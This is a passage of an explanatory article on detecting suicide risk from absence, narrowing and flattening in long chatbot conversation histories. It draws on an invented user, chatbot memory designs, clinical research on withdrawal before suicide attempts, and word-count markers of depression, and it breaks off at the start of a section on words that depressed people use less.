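# Detecting Risk from Absence and Contraction in Long Conversation Histories

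## What is a signal of absence or contraction?

A signal of absence or contraction is a sign of possible trouble in what a person has stopped saying. For example, someone may stop mentioning a friend who used to come up every week, or may write about only one thing after once writing about a dozen. Relatives and therapists can notice such changes because they know the person over time. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may now be in a similar position. Many people write to the same chatbot for months or years, and a program could in principle check the record of those conversations for what has gone missing.

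The most obvious thing to look for in that record is an explicit cue, which is a sign of risk stated outright, such as a mention of suicide. Looking only for explicit cues would miss many people. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier time each study examined. The share was nearer 80% outside psychiatric settings. Results varied widely between studies, and none of the data came from chatbot conversations, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they are a reason to ask what else might change in a person's writing.

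### One invented user

Nora is an invented user who talks to a chatbot several times a week. Her history (all her conversations with it, in chronological order) falls into two periods. Each conversation, or session, has one main subject.

| Main subject | Early period (40 sessions) | Later period (15 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 12 | 2 |
| Music | 10 | 1 |
| Friends | 8 | 0 |
| Family | 6 | 0 |
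| Sleep | 4 | 12 |

No message in either period contains an explicit cue.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 volunteers, who averaged about 461 conversations over 714 days. At that pace, Nora's early period lasts two months and her later one a little over three weeks. But every volunteer had at least 100 conversations, and a light user might need a year to produce enough conversations for the same table.

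Absence means that something a person used to mention, or that a reader would expect them to mention, is missing from their later conversations. In her fifteen later sessions, Nora names no friend or relative, even in passing, including her friend Ines, whom she mentioned often in the spring. The table can't fully establish this because it records only main subjects, and a session about sleep could still include a line about a sister's visit. Absence also covers something mentioned only once, if most people would expect to hear more about it. For example, Nora might say near the end of the early period that her band plays its first concert on Saturday, and then never say how it went.

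Contraction is a shrinking range of subjects, people, activities or plans across a history. Nora goes from five subjects to three, and one of the three takes up most of her sessions. Absence and contraction often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If Nora had stopped mentioning her friends and taken up chess, gardening and Portuguese, her friends would be absent even though her range had grown. Her range would have narrowed with nothing absent if she had kept all five subjects but spent eleven of the fifteen sessions on sleep.

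Flattening is a loss of variety in a person's vocabulary, emotion or style compared with their own earlier writing. Counting subjects does not detect it, because the change is in the wording. Suppose Nora's early messages ran to a paragraph, made jokes about the drummer and swung between delight and irritation, while her later ones are mostly versions of "awake again, tired". Part of that change could come from writing about one subject instead of five, which takes fewer words. It is fairer to compare her twelve later sessions on sleep with her four early ones on the same subject. If those four were also funny and varied, her writing has flattened.

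All of these concern the user's silences. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how often a chatbot left out support that clinicians would expect, such as following up after a crisis.

### The need for a baseline

None of these signals exists in a text alone. Two sessions about work out of fifteen is low for Nora but might be high for a retired person. Somebody who has only ever asked a chatbot for recipes has a very narrow range but no contraction. Each signal has to be measured against a baseline, meaning the person's own earlier pattern. This is a within-person comparison, which compares someone with themselves at another time rather than with other people.

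Other people's histories still help in judging how unusual a change is. Among the volunteers Karnam and colleagues studied, the variety of subjects per person, measured by Shannon diversity, rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. This measure goes up when subjects are more numerous and more evenly spread. Nora's narrowing is therefore the opposite of the trend, at least in that sample. However, the rise steepened after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a new model. A person's range of subjects depends partly on what the product is useful for at the time, so a baseline from before a product change may be a poor guide to what comes after.

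Mistakes in sorting sessions by subject, whether made by a person or a model, also affect the baseline. Karnam and colleagues had a language model label the subject of each conversation, and people who checked a sample found 70% of the labels correct. Errors at that rate would make the counts in a table as small as Nora's less accurate, but they would be very unlikely to turn eight sessions about friends into none.

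### Why a filter on single messages cannot detect it

Many safety tools are filters that score a piece of text for harmful content. OpenAI offers developers one that scores text or images for categories of harm. Its self-harm categories include intent and instructions, both of which a text can contain.

A filter of this type would score Nora's later messages one at a time. "I was awake at four again" contains nothing to flag. She could have typed the same sentence in one of her early sessions on sleep, and a filter given only that sentence must treat it the same way in both periods. A better filter would not help, because the difference between the two periods is not in any single message. The silence about Ines is even harder to detect this way, since there is no message to score.

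The one exception is a message that includes its own baseline, such as "I used to see Ines every week and now I don't see anyone." A single-message filter could catch that sentence because the user has already made the comparison, but none of Nora's messages do this.

Reading messages in isolation loses information even about things that are present. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and found that when one reply showed a risk factor, the next was more likely than usual to show it too. A filter that scores each reply separately misses this clustering but still catches the individual cases, whereas an absence has no individual cases to catch.

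OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something else when read with earlier signs of distress, and that risk can build up across separate conversations. But the earlier signs it describes are things the user wrote.

### What a model receives from a long history

If single messages are not enough, the natural remedy is to give the model the whole conversation history. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so this depends on the software around it putting earlier conversations back into its input.

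The input has a maximum size, called the context window. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, and likens it to working memory. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* says that Anthropic's leading Claude models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

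Nora's history would fit. The volunteers in *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged six exchanges per conversation, so her 55 sessions would contain about 330 exchanges. If we guess that each message and its reply total 500 tokens, her history would be about 165,000 tokens. The average volunteer's complete history would be about 1.4 million tokens by the same guess, and would not fit.

In practice, size often does not matter, because chat products do not routinely load the whole history. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users that memory does not keep every detail and that ChatGPT does not search past conversations for every response. The model gets a selection of the history, and that selection comes in several forms.

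Stored memories are short notes about the user, which the software adds to later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 such notes from an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory. The system had created 96% of them without the user asking. Among notes with psychological content, 73% recorded a desire or preference and only 14% an emotion. A note of this type might record that Nora plays bass in a band, but not how often she brings the band up, and it would look just as true a month after she stopped. The notes rarely record moods, where flattening would show. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that by default Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health. Insomnia, the one subject that grew in Nora's later period, may well count as health and so leave no trace in Claude's memory.

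When a single conversation nears the limit of the context window, Claude's software replaces it with a short summary, which may drop details. Anthropic calls this compaction. ChatGPT's newer memory works across conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that keeps rewriting what the system holds about a user to keep it current. In August, for example, it changes a note that somebody is going to Singapore in July to say that they went. This is sensible for restaurant tips, but the process is not designed to preserve an old baseline. If "has trouble sleeping" replaces "sees Ines on Thursdays, rehearses at weekends", the summary is accurate, but the system can no longer compare the user's current routine with the earlier one. OpenAI also produces safety summaries, which are short temporary notes that carry safety-relevant facts from earlier conversations into later ones.

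Chatbot memory can be highly selective. Min and colleagues built a memory system for their experiments based on published accounts of how commercial chatbots work. Before each turn, the model received at most 6,144 tokens of memory, consisting of a core profile, followed by dated session summaries and then notes by topic. A check before storage kept out incidental remarks. These include passing mentions of friends, which anyone would need in order to notice that the friends had gone.

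Finally, retrieval searches past conversations for passages that match a query and adds them to the input. *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* suggests asking what the user and Claude discussed about a given topic. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that longer context windows do not replace retrieval, and cites evidence that a modest context with well-aimed retrieval does better than a very long one on many tasks. However, someone has to suspect a disappearance before they can aim a search at it. If someone thought to search for "Ines", the results would be a string of early sessions, and their dates would show that she drops out.

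The system that looks for the change can be separate from the chatbot that talks to Nora. A company or researcher could give her history to an LLM judge, a language model that assesses texts or conversations. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists several forms the assessment can take, including a score, a choice between two texts, a ranking and a critique. Dash and colleagues used an LLM judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each stored memory followed from what the user had said, and its ratings agreed with those of two human readers about 94% of the time on a sample of 50. That task involves comparing a note with what the user said, which is different from noticing what is missing. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges and found that those giving stable answers on repeated runs often had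 a severe position bias, meaning that the order of the material affected their verdicts. And a judge that receives only a summary of Nora's history is no better placed than the chatbot to detect the change.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three separate questions, which are whether something changed, whether the change indicates risk, and whether the system should act. As a result, a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

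Anyone with Nora's sessions can count them and check whether something changed in the text. A program that reports "friends and family no longer appear, and most sessions now concern sleep" is right, whatever is going on in her life.

To tell whether the change indicates risk, we would need to know how people with similar changes fared later, which Nora's messages alone can't show. If a program marks Nora as at risk and she is fine, that is a false alarm, even if the program described the change correctly.

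Whether to act depends not only on the size of the risk but also on what the action is, what harm it would do if the suspicion is wrong, and what Nora has agreed to. A weak predictor can justify a conversation without justifying an emergency call, and even explicit cues can be weak predictors. In the cohort studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, only 1.7% of people who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide over an average follow-up of nine years, but McHugh and colleagues still hold that every patient who expresses such thoughts needs a careful clinical assessment.

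Knowing about a danger also doesn't settle what to do or when. Min and colleagues simulated 14,256 long histories, based on the real chats of 22 people, and in most of them inserted a session in which the user openly described a crisis. Even after this disclosure, 7.4% of the chatbot's advice came before the user was ready for it, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same histories.

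Nora's table would look the same under several explanations. Her employer may have moved her to night shifts, so that sleep is now her main practical problem and she wants advice about it, while she tells Ines everything else over dinner. Or she may now discuss the other subjects in places this record doesn't cover. Her company may provide its own assistant for work, and she may keep the band in a separate project. Claude gives each project its own memory, and OpenAI notes that temporary chats in ChatGPT create no memories. Or she may have stopped seeing people and stopped playing, and be lying awake at four with nothing else to report.

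## What do clinicians know about withdrawal and narrowing before a crisis?

The psychiatric literature on withdrawal and narrowing before suicide is decades older than chatbots. Most of what psychiatrists know comes from patients, people who survived an attempt and bereaved families, so it concerns behaviour that somebody saw or remembered. It helps in judging whether a change like Nora's could matter, but much less in judging whether the change would be visible in text.

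### Constriction

*Symptoms of the suicide crisis syndrome and associated risk factors* (Melby, Høyen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a presuicidal syndrome, a recognisable state of mind before suicide, to the Austrian psychiatrist Erwin Ringel in 1958. Ringel's syndrome has three parts: constriction, which is a narrowing of the person's life and mind; aggression that the person holds back from others and turns on themselves; and fantasies of suicide. Only the fantasies are likely to produce an explicit cue, and only if the person writes them down.

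Ringel distinguished four kinds of constriction by what narrows. Ringel was describing patients, so the last column of this table is a guess at how each kind might look in a chatbot history.

| What narrows | How it appears in the person | What might change in a history |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Circumstances seem to close in and leave no way out | Plans disappear and one problem fills most sessions |
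| Feeling | Emotions and thoughts all run in one direction | Jokes, irritation and pleasure give way to a single mood |
| Relationships | Contacts fall away or stop mattering | Names no longer appear |
| Values | Interests and commitments lose their worth | Hobbies, work and causes drop out |

The rows on relationships and values correspond fairly well to absence and contraction, but the row on feeling is a poorer match for flattening. Someone whose emotions all run one way may still write about them forcefully. Three furious pages about a single grievance, for example, are narrow but not flat. *Crisis Concept Re-loaded?* (Voros, Tenyi and colleagues, 2021) also describes the course of Ringel's syndrome as fluctuating, so one lively session in a bad month would not rule it out.

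Edwin Shneidman, an American psychologist and a founder of the study of suicide, used the word "constriction" more specifically, to mean a narrowing of the options a person can see until the only ones left are a complete solution to the problem or death. The idea is part of a larger model, which Pompili (2024), a former student of Shneidman's, sets out sympathetically in *On mental pain and suicide risk in modern psychiatry*. In that model, suicide is an escape from mental pain that the person judges unbearable, and most people in this state would rather live if the pain could stop. Shneidman paid particular attention to the word "therefore", which marks the step in a person's reasoning from the pain to the conclusion that they must die.

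Ringel's constriction covers a person's life as well as their thinking, while Shneidman's covers only thinking. This difference matters for detection. A man who still plays football every Thursday and mentions his teammates every Friday may be able to imagine only one way out of his debts. Counting the topics and friends he mentions would not reveal this, because the narrowing is in how he reasons about the debts.

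### The "ominous quiet"

Ringel also described an "ominous quiet" before some suicides. *Suicide risk in schizophrenia* (Pompili, Amador and colleagues, 2007) collects this and similar observations by other clinicians. In Ringel's account, the person depends on one other person for a time before becoming completely isolated. Tähkä held that people who have finally decided to die stop sending emotional messages, so those around them become less concerned. This might be why a suicide so often surprises staff who knew the patient was in danger. Patients who have complained bitterly about their treatment stop complaining. Some who have been tense and restless suddenly become calm, possibly because having a plan makes them feel less helpless.

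If this is right, the quiet would look like recovery to any system that monitors for distress. If Nora stopped writing about her insomnia next week, the obvious explanation would be that she was sleeping again, and that would usually be correct. But Pompili and colleagues list "apparent improvement" among the risk factors for suicide in schizophrenia.

But the evidence that patients go quiet before suicide is thin. It consists largely of clinicians' impressions of psychiatric patients after a death, with no count of how many other patients went quiet and got better. Pompili and colleagues report that there is no uniform picture of the period immediately before suicide, and that some patients become more paranoid and accusing. Their review also found that patients with the deficit form of schizophrenia, whose emotional flatness and sparse speech are lasting features of the illness, had a lower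 risk of suicide than other patients with schizophrenia. This is a reason not to treat a flat voice as a warning in itself. At most, the warning sign would be a change towards flatness in someone who was not flat before.

### Two proposed crisis syndromes

Two research groups have tried to turn the older descriptions into diagnoses with explicit criteria that clinicians can check and researchers can test. The psychiatrist Igor Galynker proposed suicide crisis syndrome, and the psychologist Thomas Joiner and colleagues proposed acute suicidal affective disturbance. Voros and colleagues compare the two and conclude that most of the symptoms already appear in the older descriptions.

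| | Suicide crisis syndrome | Acute suicidal affective disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | A persistent or recurring feeling of entrapment, with an urgent need to escape | A drastic rise in suicidal intent over hours or days |
| Suicidal thoughts | Possible but not required | Required, since rising intent is the core feature |
| Withdrawal | One of four groups of accompanying symptoms; covers reduced social activity and evasive communication | One form of alienation from others; alienation from oneself, such as self-hatred, can take its place |
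| Rigidity | A symptom of lost cognitive control, alongside rumination | No separate criterion; the closest is a belief that the situation can never change |

Commentary and diagnostic criteria give withdrawal different weight. Voros and colleagues call it a key symptom of acute suicidal affective disturbance and a secondary one in suicide crisis syndrome. Yet under the criteria they print for acute suicidal affective disturbance, a patient who hates himself but still sees his friends can qualify. The criteria they print for suicide crisis syndrome require only one of the four groups of accompanying symptoms. Melby and colleagues, whose co-authors include Galynker, require at least one symptom from every group, so a patient must show some withdrawal to meet their criteria.

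Evasive communication is the one part of withdrawal that takes place in language. A user who answers "how was the weekend?" with "fine, anyway, can you fix this spreadsheet" is arguably being evasive, but busy people also answer this way.

Neither syndrome is an accepted diagnosis. Melby and colleagues report that questionnaires for suicide crisis syndrome have helped predict suicidal behaviour soon after patients leave hospital, but that nobody has yet established a link between the syndrome and deaths by suicide. They also cite a ten-country survey in which about 10% of people outside psychiatric care met the criteria by self-report. Either many of those people were in ordinary distress, or a state that supposedly precedes suicide is common among people who will never attempt it.

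### Why one of them does not require suicidal thoughts

Galynker designed suicide crisis syndrome for patients whose answers to direct questions might mislead. The training manual *Imminent Suicide Risk Assessment in high-risk individuals denying suicidal ideation or intent* (Galynker, 2023) is written for clinicians who assess this group. The theory is that entrapment comes first and the idea of suicide may come late, as the only way out the person can see, so patients who are asked about suicide too early will truthfully deny thinking about it.

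PsychiatryOnline's *Suicidal Crisis* (2019) illustrates the theory with a middle-aged woman who is going through a divorce while her supervisor threatens to fire her. She fears that if she loses her job, she will also lose custody of her daughter. She loses touch with her friends because she is embarrassed. She hardly sleeps, can't stop thinking about her predicament and feels cornered. If she used a chatbot, her history might closely resemble Nora's later period, with no mention of friends and frequent mentions of sleep and work.

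Some evidence suggests that suicidal thoughts can arise shortly before an attempt. *A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts* (Bagge, Littlefield and colleagues, 2022) cites an Austrian study of 82 patients who had attempted suicide. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of that attempt and making it. The question concerned only the current episode, so they may have had suicidal thoughts before. Still, a clinician who saw those patients an hour earlier might have found nothing to record.

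Some people have suicidal thoughts and do not disclose them. The studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled can't separate these people from those who did not yet have such thoughts. Melby and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a Norwegian acute ward, where half of the patients asked at discharge said they had withheld some information about suicidal thoughts during their stay.

Melby and colleagues examined the admission records of 710 patients at a hospital in Trondheim for symptoms of suicide crisis syndrome. The 72 patients with the most symptoms were less likely than the rest to have reported suicidal thoughts in the month before admission, with odds about a third as high. Yet the admitting clinicians were more likely to judge them at high risk of suicide, with odds 2.4 times as high. This fits the claim that stated thoughts are a poor guide to danger but doesn't prove it. The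 clinicians may have based their judgement on the same agitation and confusion that the researchers later counted, and the comparison didn't include later suicide attempts. The high-symptom patients were also much more often in hospital against their will, so some may have been too ill to describe their thoughts and others unwilling to.

Melby and colleagues coded each symptom in the Trondheim records as present, explicitly denied or not reported. Clinicians had so seldom written anything about withdrawal or entrapment that the researchers left both out of the main comparison. The patients may have been withdrawn, but staff would have had to ask, and suicide crisis syndrome was barely known when those patients arrived. A blank in a medical record is weak evidence about the patient because it depends on what the clinician thought to ask, and a blank in a chatbot history is weak evidence too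 because people mostly write what their current task calls for.

Families' accounts are more vivid than these figures but weaker evidence. In Psychiatric Times' *Through Their Fathers' Voices*, four fathers who lost children to suicide describe their children's agitation, sleeplessness, withdrawal and denials of suicidal thoughts. The article presents their stories as examples of suicide crisis syndrome, so it can show what the syndrome might look like at home but not how often it occurs.

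### The day of an attempt and the day before

The best evidence that withdrawal is related to the timing of an attempt comes from case-crossover studies, a design researchers first used to look for triggers of heart attacks. These studies take people who have all had the event and compare the period just before it with a very short baseline period in the same person's life. Each person serves as their own control, so anything that was the same in both periods, such as sex, upbringing or a long-standing diagnosis, can't account for a difference between them.

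*24-Hour warning signs for adolescent suicide attempts* (King, Gipson Allen and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 1,094 adolescents aged 13 to 18 who had visited American emergency departments and had at least one risk factor for suicide. Every two weeks for 18 months, they received a short text-message survey that asked about suicide attempts, among other things. When someone reported an attempt, interviewers telephoned, on average 12 days later. They asked about the 24 hours before the attempt, then asked the same questions about a control period, usually the preceding 24 hours. Although 274 adolescents reported an attempt by text, 95 of them said on the telephone that they had not made one, and others fell outside the time limit or could not be reached. The researchers completed interviews with 105 adolescents and, separately, with parents of 72 of them.

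The adolescents reported withdrawing from people or activities on 41% of control days and 70% of attempt days. The published totals and odds ratio are enough to calculate how the 105 individuals divide.

| | Withdrawn on the control day | Not withdrawn on the control day |
|---|---|---|
| **Withdrawn on the attempt day** | 40 | 33 |
| **Not withdrawn on the attempt day** | 3 | 29 |

The odds ratio in this design excludes the 69 adolescents who gave the same answer for both days. It is the number who withdrew only on the attempt day (33) divided by the number who withdrew only on the control day (three), which gives 11. Because only three adolescents are in the second group, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 35.9. Parents' reports were similar, with withdrawal on 26% of control days and 53% of attempt days, an odds ratio of 10.5. In both sets of interviews,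 withdrawal was still associated with the attempt day after the researchers adjusted for the other behaviours on their list.

Withdrawal was also more common than explicit warnings. Only 38% of the adolescents said they had communicated anything suicidal on the day of the attempt.

But the table also shows that withdrawal is a limited sign. Of the 73 adolescents who were withdrawn before the attempt, 40 had also been withdrawn the day before. Another 29 adolescents were not withdrawn on either day. Withdrawal changed from one day to the next in fewer than a third of cases. Because the question allowed only yes or no, an adolescent who went from skipping dinner to refusing to leave the bedroom would have counted as unchanged.

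The design can barely detect slow changes, which are the ones a long conversation history might capture. Someone who gradually stopped seeing friends over six weeks would be withdrawn on both days and contribute nothing to the odds ratio. The 40 adolescents who were withdrawn on both days may include people like that, or people who had always kept to themselves, but two days of data aren't enough to distinguish them. Similarly, King and colleagues point out that a parent will find it harder to notice worsening sleep in a child who always sleeps badly than in one who has just started to.

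*Suicidal Thoughts and Trajectories of Psychopathological and Behavioral Symptoms in Adolescence* covers a longer period, though it concerns suicidal thoughts and not attempts. Researchers followed young people for more than six years and found that social withdrawal was associated with suicidal thoughts, particularly when it persisted or increased. According to the study, other people often notice withdrawal more readily than low mood. The study's measurements were too few and far apart to show whether a change over three weeks, like Nora's, means anything.

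### The last six hours in adults

Bagge and colleagues applied the case-crossover design to 349 adults admitted to five American hospitals after a suicide attempt. Interviewers saw the patients about four days after the attempt on average and helped each one reconstruct, hour by hour, where they had been and what they had done. The interviewers then asked about the six hours before the attempt and the same six hours on the previous day.

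The study did not measure withdrawal as a behaviour, only related feelings, so it can neither confirm nor contradict the finding in adolescents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rating for feeling alone rose from 3.5 to 4.3, and for not belonging from 3.4 to 4.2. Each rating distinguished the two periods on its own, but neither did once the analysis included the other feelings or thoughts that rose at the same time, such as emptiness and having no reason to live. This does not make loneliness irrelevant, because the items overlap heavily. The patients already felt very alone 24 hours earlier, which again suggests that much of their isolation had built up before the period the study covered.

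Nine signs together distinguished attempt periods from control periods fairly well. For a randomly chosen attempt period and control period, the combined score would be higher for the attempt period about 80% of the time. The signs included drinking alcohol, a recent conflict or loss in a relationship, putting one's affairs in order, and suicidal communication, though only 27% of patients had made any such communication in those six hours.

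Both studies fit poorly with the ominous quiet. The adults reported more fear, hostility and emptiness as the attempt approached. The adolescents reported emotional pain, self-hatred and a rush of feelings. These findings could be consistent with Ringel if people look calm when they are not, or if the quiet affects only a minority, perhaps mainly in psychiatric wards. Neither study measured how people appeared or wrote. But neither supports the idea that inner feelings go flat in the final hours, so a program that treated flattening as a sign of an imminent attempt would be relying only on the older clinical impressions.

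The main weakness of both studies is that they rely on memory. Participants knew which day had ended in an attempt, and people look for reasons. The design cancels out biases that affect both days equally, such as a tendency to exaggerate, but not a tendency to remember the attempt day as worse than it was. To limit this problem, King and colleagues first built a calendar of each day's events, then asked how each day had been instead of what had changed, because people are poor at reporting change in their own states. In a later review in *Suicide Prevention in Youth*, King, Harness and colleagues (2025) recommend telling parents and schools about these warning signs, but also call for replication in more diverse samples.

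The studies show that withdrawal is more common on the day of an attempt than on the day before. They do not show how often a withdrawn person goes on to make an attempt, and better recall would not fix this, because everyone in the main analyses had also attempted suicide. In the adolescent study, the withdrawal rate was 41% even on control days, which by definition did not end in an attempt.

### Signs that families recognised afterwards

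*Suicide warning signs that are challenging to recognize* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) studied 36 South Korean adolescents who had died by suicide. It used psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind by interviewing people who were close to them. The interviewers, most of them child psychiatrists, spent about three hours with a parent, usually the mother.

Looking back, parents identified at least one warning sign in 29 of the 36 cases. In the other seven they did not know. Lee and colleagues report that families had found the danger hard to recognise at the time, and other interview findings help to explain why. Half of the parents had thought their child was happy at school. Sixteen of the adolescents belonged to a school club, and parents knew of an abrupt fall in marks in only three cases. Many of the adolescents were avoidant or submissive by temperament,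 and Lee and colleagues suggest that adults mistook their compliance for maturity. Their silence was usual for them, so even an attentive parent who knew the child well had little change to notice. Haenel (1983), in *Die Beurteilung des Suizidrisikos*, quotes Ringel as saying that people have become so out of touch with one another that they have no idea what is going on in anyone else, which fits these families.

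Hindsight probably inflates the figure of 29. The interviewers explained warning signs to grieving parents, with examples, and then asked whether they had seen any. The study had no comparison group of living adolescents whose parents answered the same questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the signs often resemble ordinary symptoms of depression, or behaviour common in students with no suicidal thoughts. Pompili cautions more generally that, with this method, different informants describing the same dead person agree only poorly to moderately well.

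Verbal signs were the most common type in the study, appearing in 25 cases, ahead of behavioural and emotional signs. So some of the signs the families missed may have been things their children said, which a chatbot that looked only for explicit cues might have caught if the children had typed them. The published totals do not count withdrawal separately.

### From behaviour to text

None of these researchers examined conversations with a chatbot. Their findings concern observed behaviour, which can differ from what people write about. A teenager who has stopped leaving her room may still write about her friends, with longing or resentment, and a program that counts names would not detect her withdrawal. Other people, perhaps including Nora, may see friends daily without mentioning them. Studies of the text messages people sent before attempts are closer to the chatbot case, but those messages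 went to other people.

Withdrawal from people could even make a history longer. Ringel described a period of dependence on one person just before complete isolation, and for some users that last remaining contact may be a chatbot. Their sessions would become more frequent and perhaps more emotional, while the names of other people disappeared from them. A system that treated heavy use as a sign of customer satisfaction would misinterpret this pattern. This is speculative, because Ringel had a human rescuer in mind.

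The time windows in the clinical evidence do not match how often people use chatbots either. If a user had sessions as often as the volunteers Karnam and colleagues studied, many 24-hour periods and most six-hour periods would contain none. The clinical evidence for withdrawal is strongest over a single day, when a chatbot is likely to have one conversation or none to compare with the baseline. Several weeks would provide enough conversations, but the clinical evidence for that span consists mostly of older descriptions and a link to suicidal thoughts.

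## How does a person's language change in depression, dissociation and suicidal crisis?

Clinicians' evidence on withdrawal concerns what people do, but psychologists have also spent decades studying what people in distress write and say, mostly by counting words. They look for linguistic markers, which are countable features of language that correlate with a mental state. Most of the best-known markers are things that depressed people say more often, so they reveal little about silence. A few are features that become less common, and the evidence for those is weaker. The researchers studied forum posts, tweets, text messages and recorded speech, not chatbot conversations, so applying their findings to a history like Nora's is an extrapolation.

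### Counting words

A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, does most of the counting. It compares a text with dictionaries, each of which is a list of words on one theme. The 2022 version has 618 words for negative emotion, such as "worry" and "cry", and 337 for positive emotion, such as "love" and "hope". The score for a category is a percentage:

score = 100 × (words in the text that are in the dictionary) ÷ (all words in the text)

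Suppose Nora writes "I can't sleep and nothing helps me." Two of the seven words, "I" and "me", are first-person singular pronouns, so the message scores 28.6% in that category.

Anyone can check such a count by hand, which is an advantage over more opaque methods. But LIWC doesn't account for context. When Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone (2018) counted words that express totality, such as "completely" and "everyone", for *In an Absolute State*, they had to subtract phrases like "not completely" and "hello everyone".

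Short texts also give unstable scores, because one word can change them a lot. Witkowska, Beneda and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Agency Patterns Signal Depressive Experiences*, cite a minimum of 25 words for reliable results, slightly more than the average tweet in their sample. Nora's "awake again, tired" has three words, so it would make more sense to pool all her messages from one or more sessions.

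A percentage can also fall when nothing has been lost. If Nora used as many positive words as ever but added long complaints about her insomnia, her percentage of positive words would drop. Anyone looking for absence needs the raw counts as well.

### Words that depressed people use more

The most familiar linguistic marker of depression is frequent use of first-person singular pronouns ("I", "me" and "my"). The usual explanation is that depression turns people's attention towards themselves. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* (Smrke, Mlakar and colleagues, 2021), a review of earlier reviews, found this link weak but well replicated. One meta-analysis it covers pooled 21 studies and found the link across ages and sexes, in speech and writing, and in private and public language. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline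 personality disorders* (2025) lists it as the most consistent finding about language in mood disorders.

Witkowska and colleagues had psychologists judge whether social media posts about the months after childbirth described the writer's own current depression. Each extra percentage point of "I" words raised the odds that the psychologists said yes by 11% on Twitter and 21% on Reddit, after adjusting for emotion words and another marker.

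But frequent use of "I" is not specific to depression. Witkowska and colleagues note that narcissistic and neurotic people also use it more, and that in one study the link with depression shrank when the researchers controlled for neuroticism. The link also depends on the subject. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* (2026) asked college students to recount good and bad experiences. Students with more depressive symptoms used more self-focused language and a more negative tone in the bad stories, but not in the good ones. If Nora wrote "I" more often after moving from music to insomnia, the change of subject alone might explain it.

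Absolutist words, such as "always", "never" and "completely", are a newer marker. Cognitive therapists have long regarded all-or-nothing thinking as part of depression, and Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone tested whether it shows in writing. They compared posts from forums on depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts with posts from general forums and forums for people with asthma, diabetes or cancer. On average, absolutist words made up 0.97% of the words in the comparison forums, 1.45% in the depression and anxiety forums, and 1.80% in the forums on suicidal thoughts. At these rates, a 200-word post would contain about two such words in the comparison forums and three or four in the others.

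The published effect sizes make these gaps look larger than they are between individual people. The usual measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores, and researchers often call 0.8 large. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone report 3.14 for the depression forums, but that figure seems to reflect variation between whole forums, which is much smaller than variation between people. Dividing the gap by the spread among individual members (standard deviations of 0.85 and 1.0 percentage points) gives only about 0.5, which is the relevant number for judging one person's writing. If scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.5 would mean that a random member of a depression forum outscores a random member of a comparison forum only about 64% of the time.

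In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026) tested the marker in daily life. They gave each of 144 German speakers a smartphone that prompted them three times a day for two weeks. At each prompt, participants described their mood aloud, said how they were coping, rated how depressed they felt and recorded a thought that might cheer them up.

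| | Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language | First posts in English-language forums | Short spoken recordings in German |
| How they identified depression | By the forum a person posted in | By clinical interview |
| Absolutist words, comparison group | 0.97% | 1.60% |
| Absolutist words, depressed group | 1.45% | 2.12% |
| Difference relative to the spread between people | About 0.5 | About 0.6 |
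| Compared people with themselves? | No | Yes |

The difference between groups also appeared in another language, in speech, and when depression was properly diagnosed. This is good evidence that depressed people use somewhat more absolutist words than people who have never been depressed.

The within-person results are much less useful. When a participant's negative recording contained more absolutist words than usual for them, they rated their mood as less depressed at that moment, the opposite of what Bauer and colleagues had predicted. Some 12 to 24 hours later, more absolutist words went with a more depressed rating instead. Bauer and colleagues suggest that sweeping statements bring brief relief but worsen mood later. But the effects are tiny. Their estimates imply that a rise of one percentage point in absolutist words goes with a change of about 0.04 points on the 11-point mood scale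 in the moment, and about 0.02 half a day later. Absolutist words also didn't predict any change in the severity of depression over the fortnight, but this was a weak test because severity hardly changed for anyone.

Translation is also a problem. The most common word on the German list was "ganz", which can mean "whole" or "quite", as in "quite good", so some speakers who were counted as absolutist were hedging.

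A marker can distinguish depressed people from others without tracking changes in a person's mood. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone found another hint of this in forums for people who felt they had recovered from depression. Posts there were very positive in tone, yet 1.31% of the words were absolutist, a rate closer to that of the depression forums than to that of the comparison group. If absolutist language is a lasting habit of people prone to depression, Nora might have used it even in the good months that form her baseline.

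### Words that they use less

Losses are the markers closest to absence, because they too are visible only by comparison with other writing.

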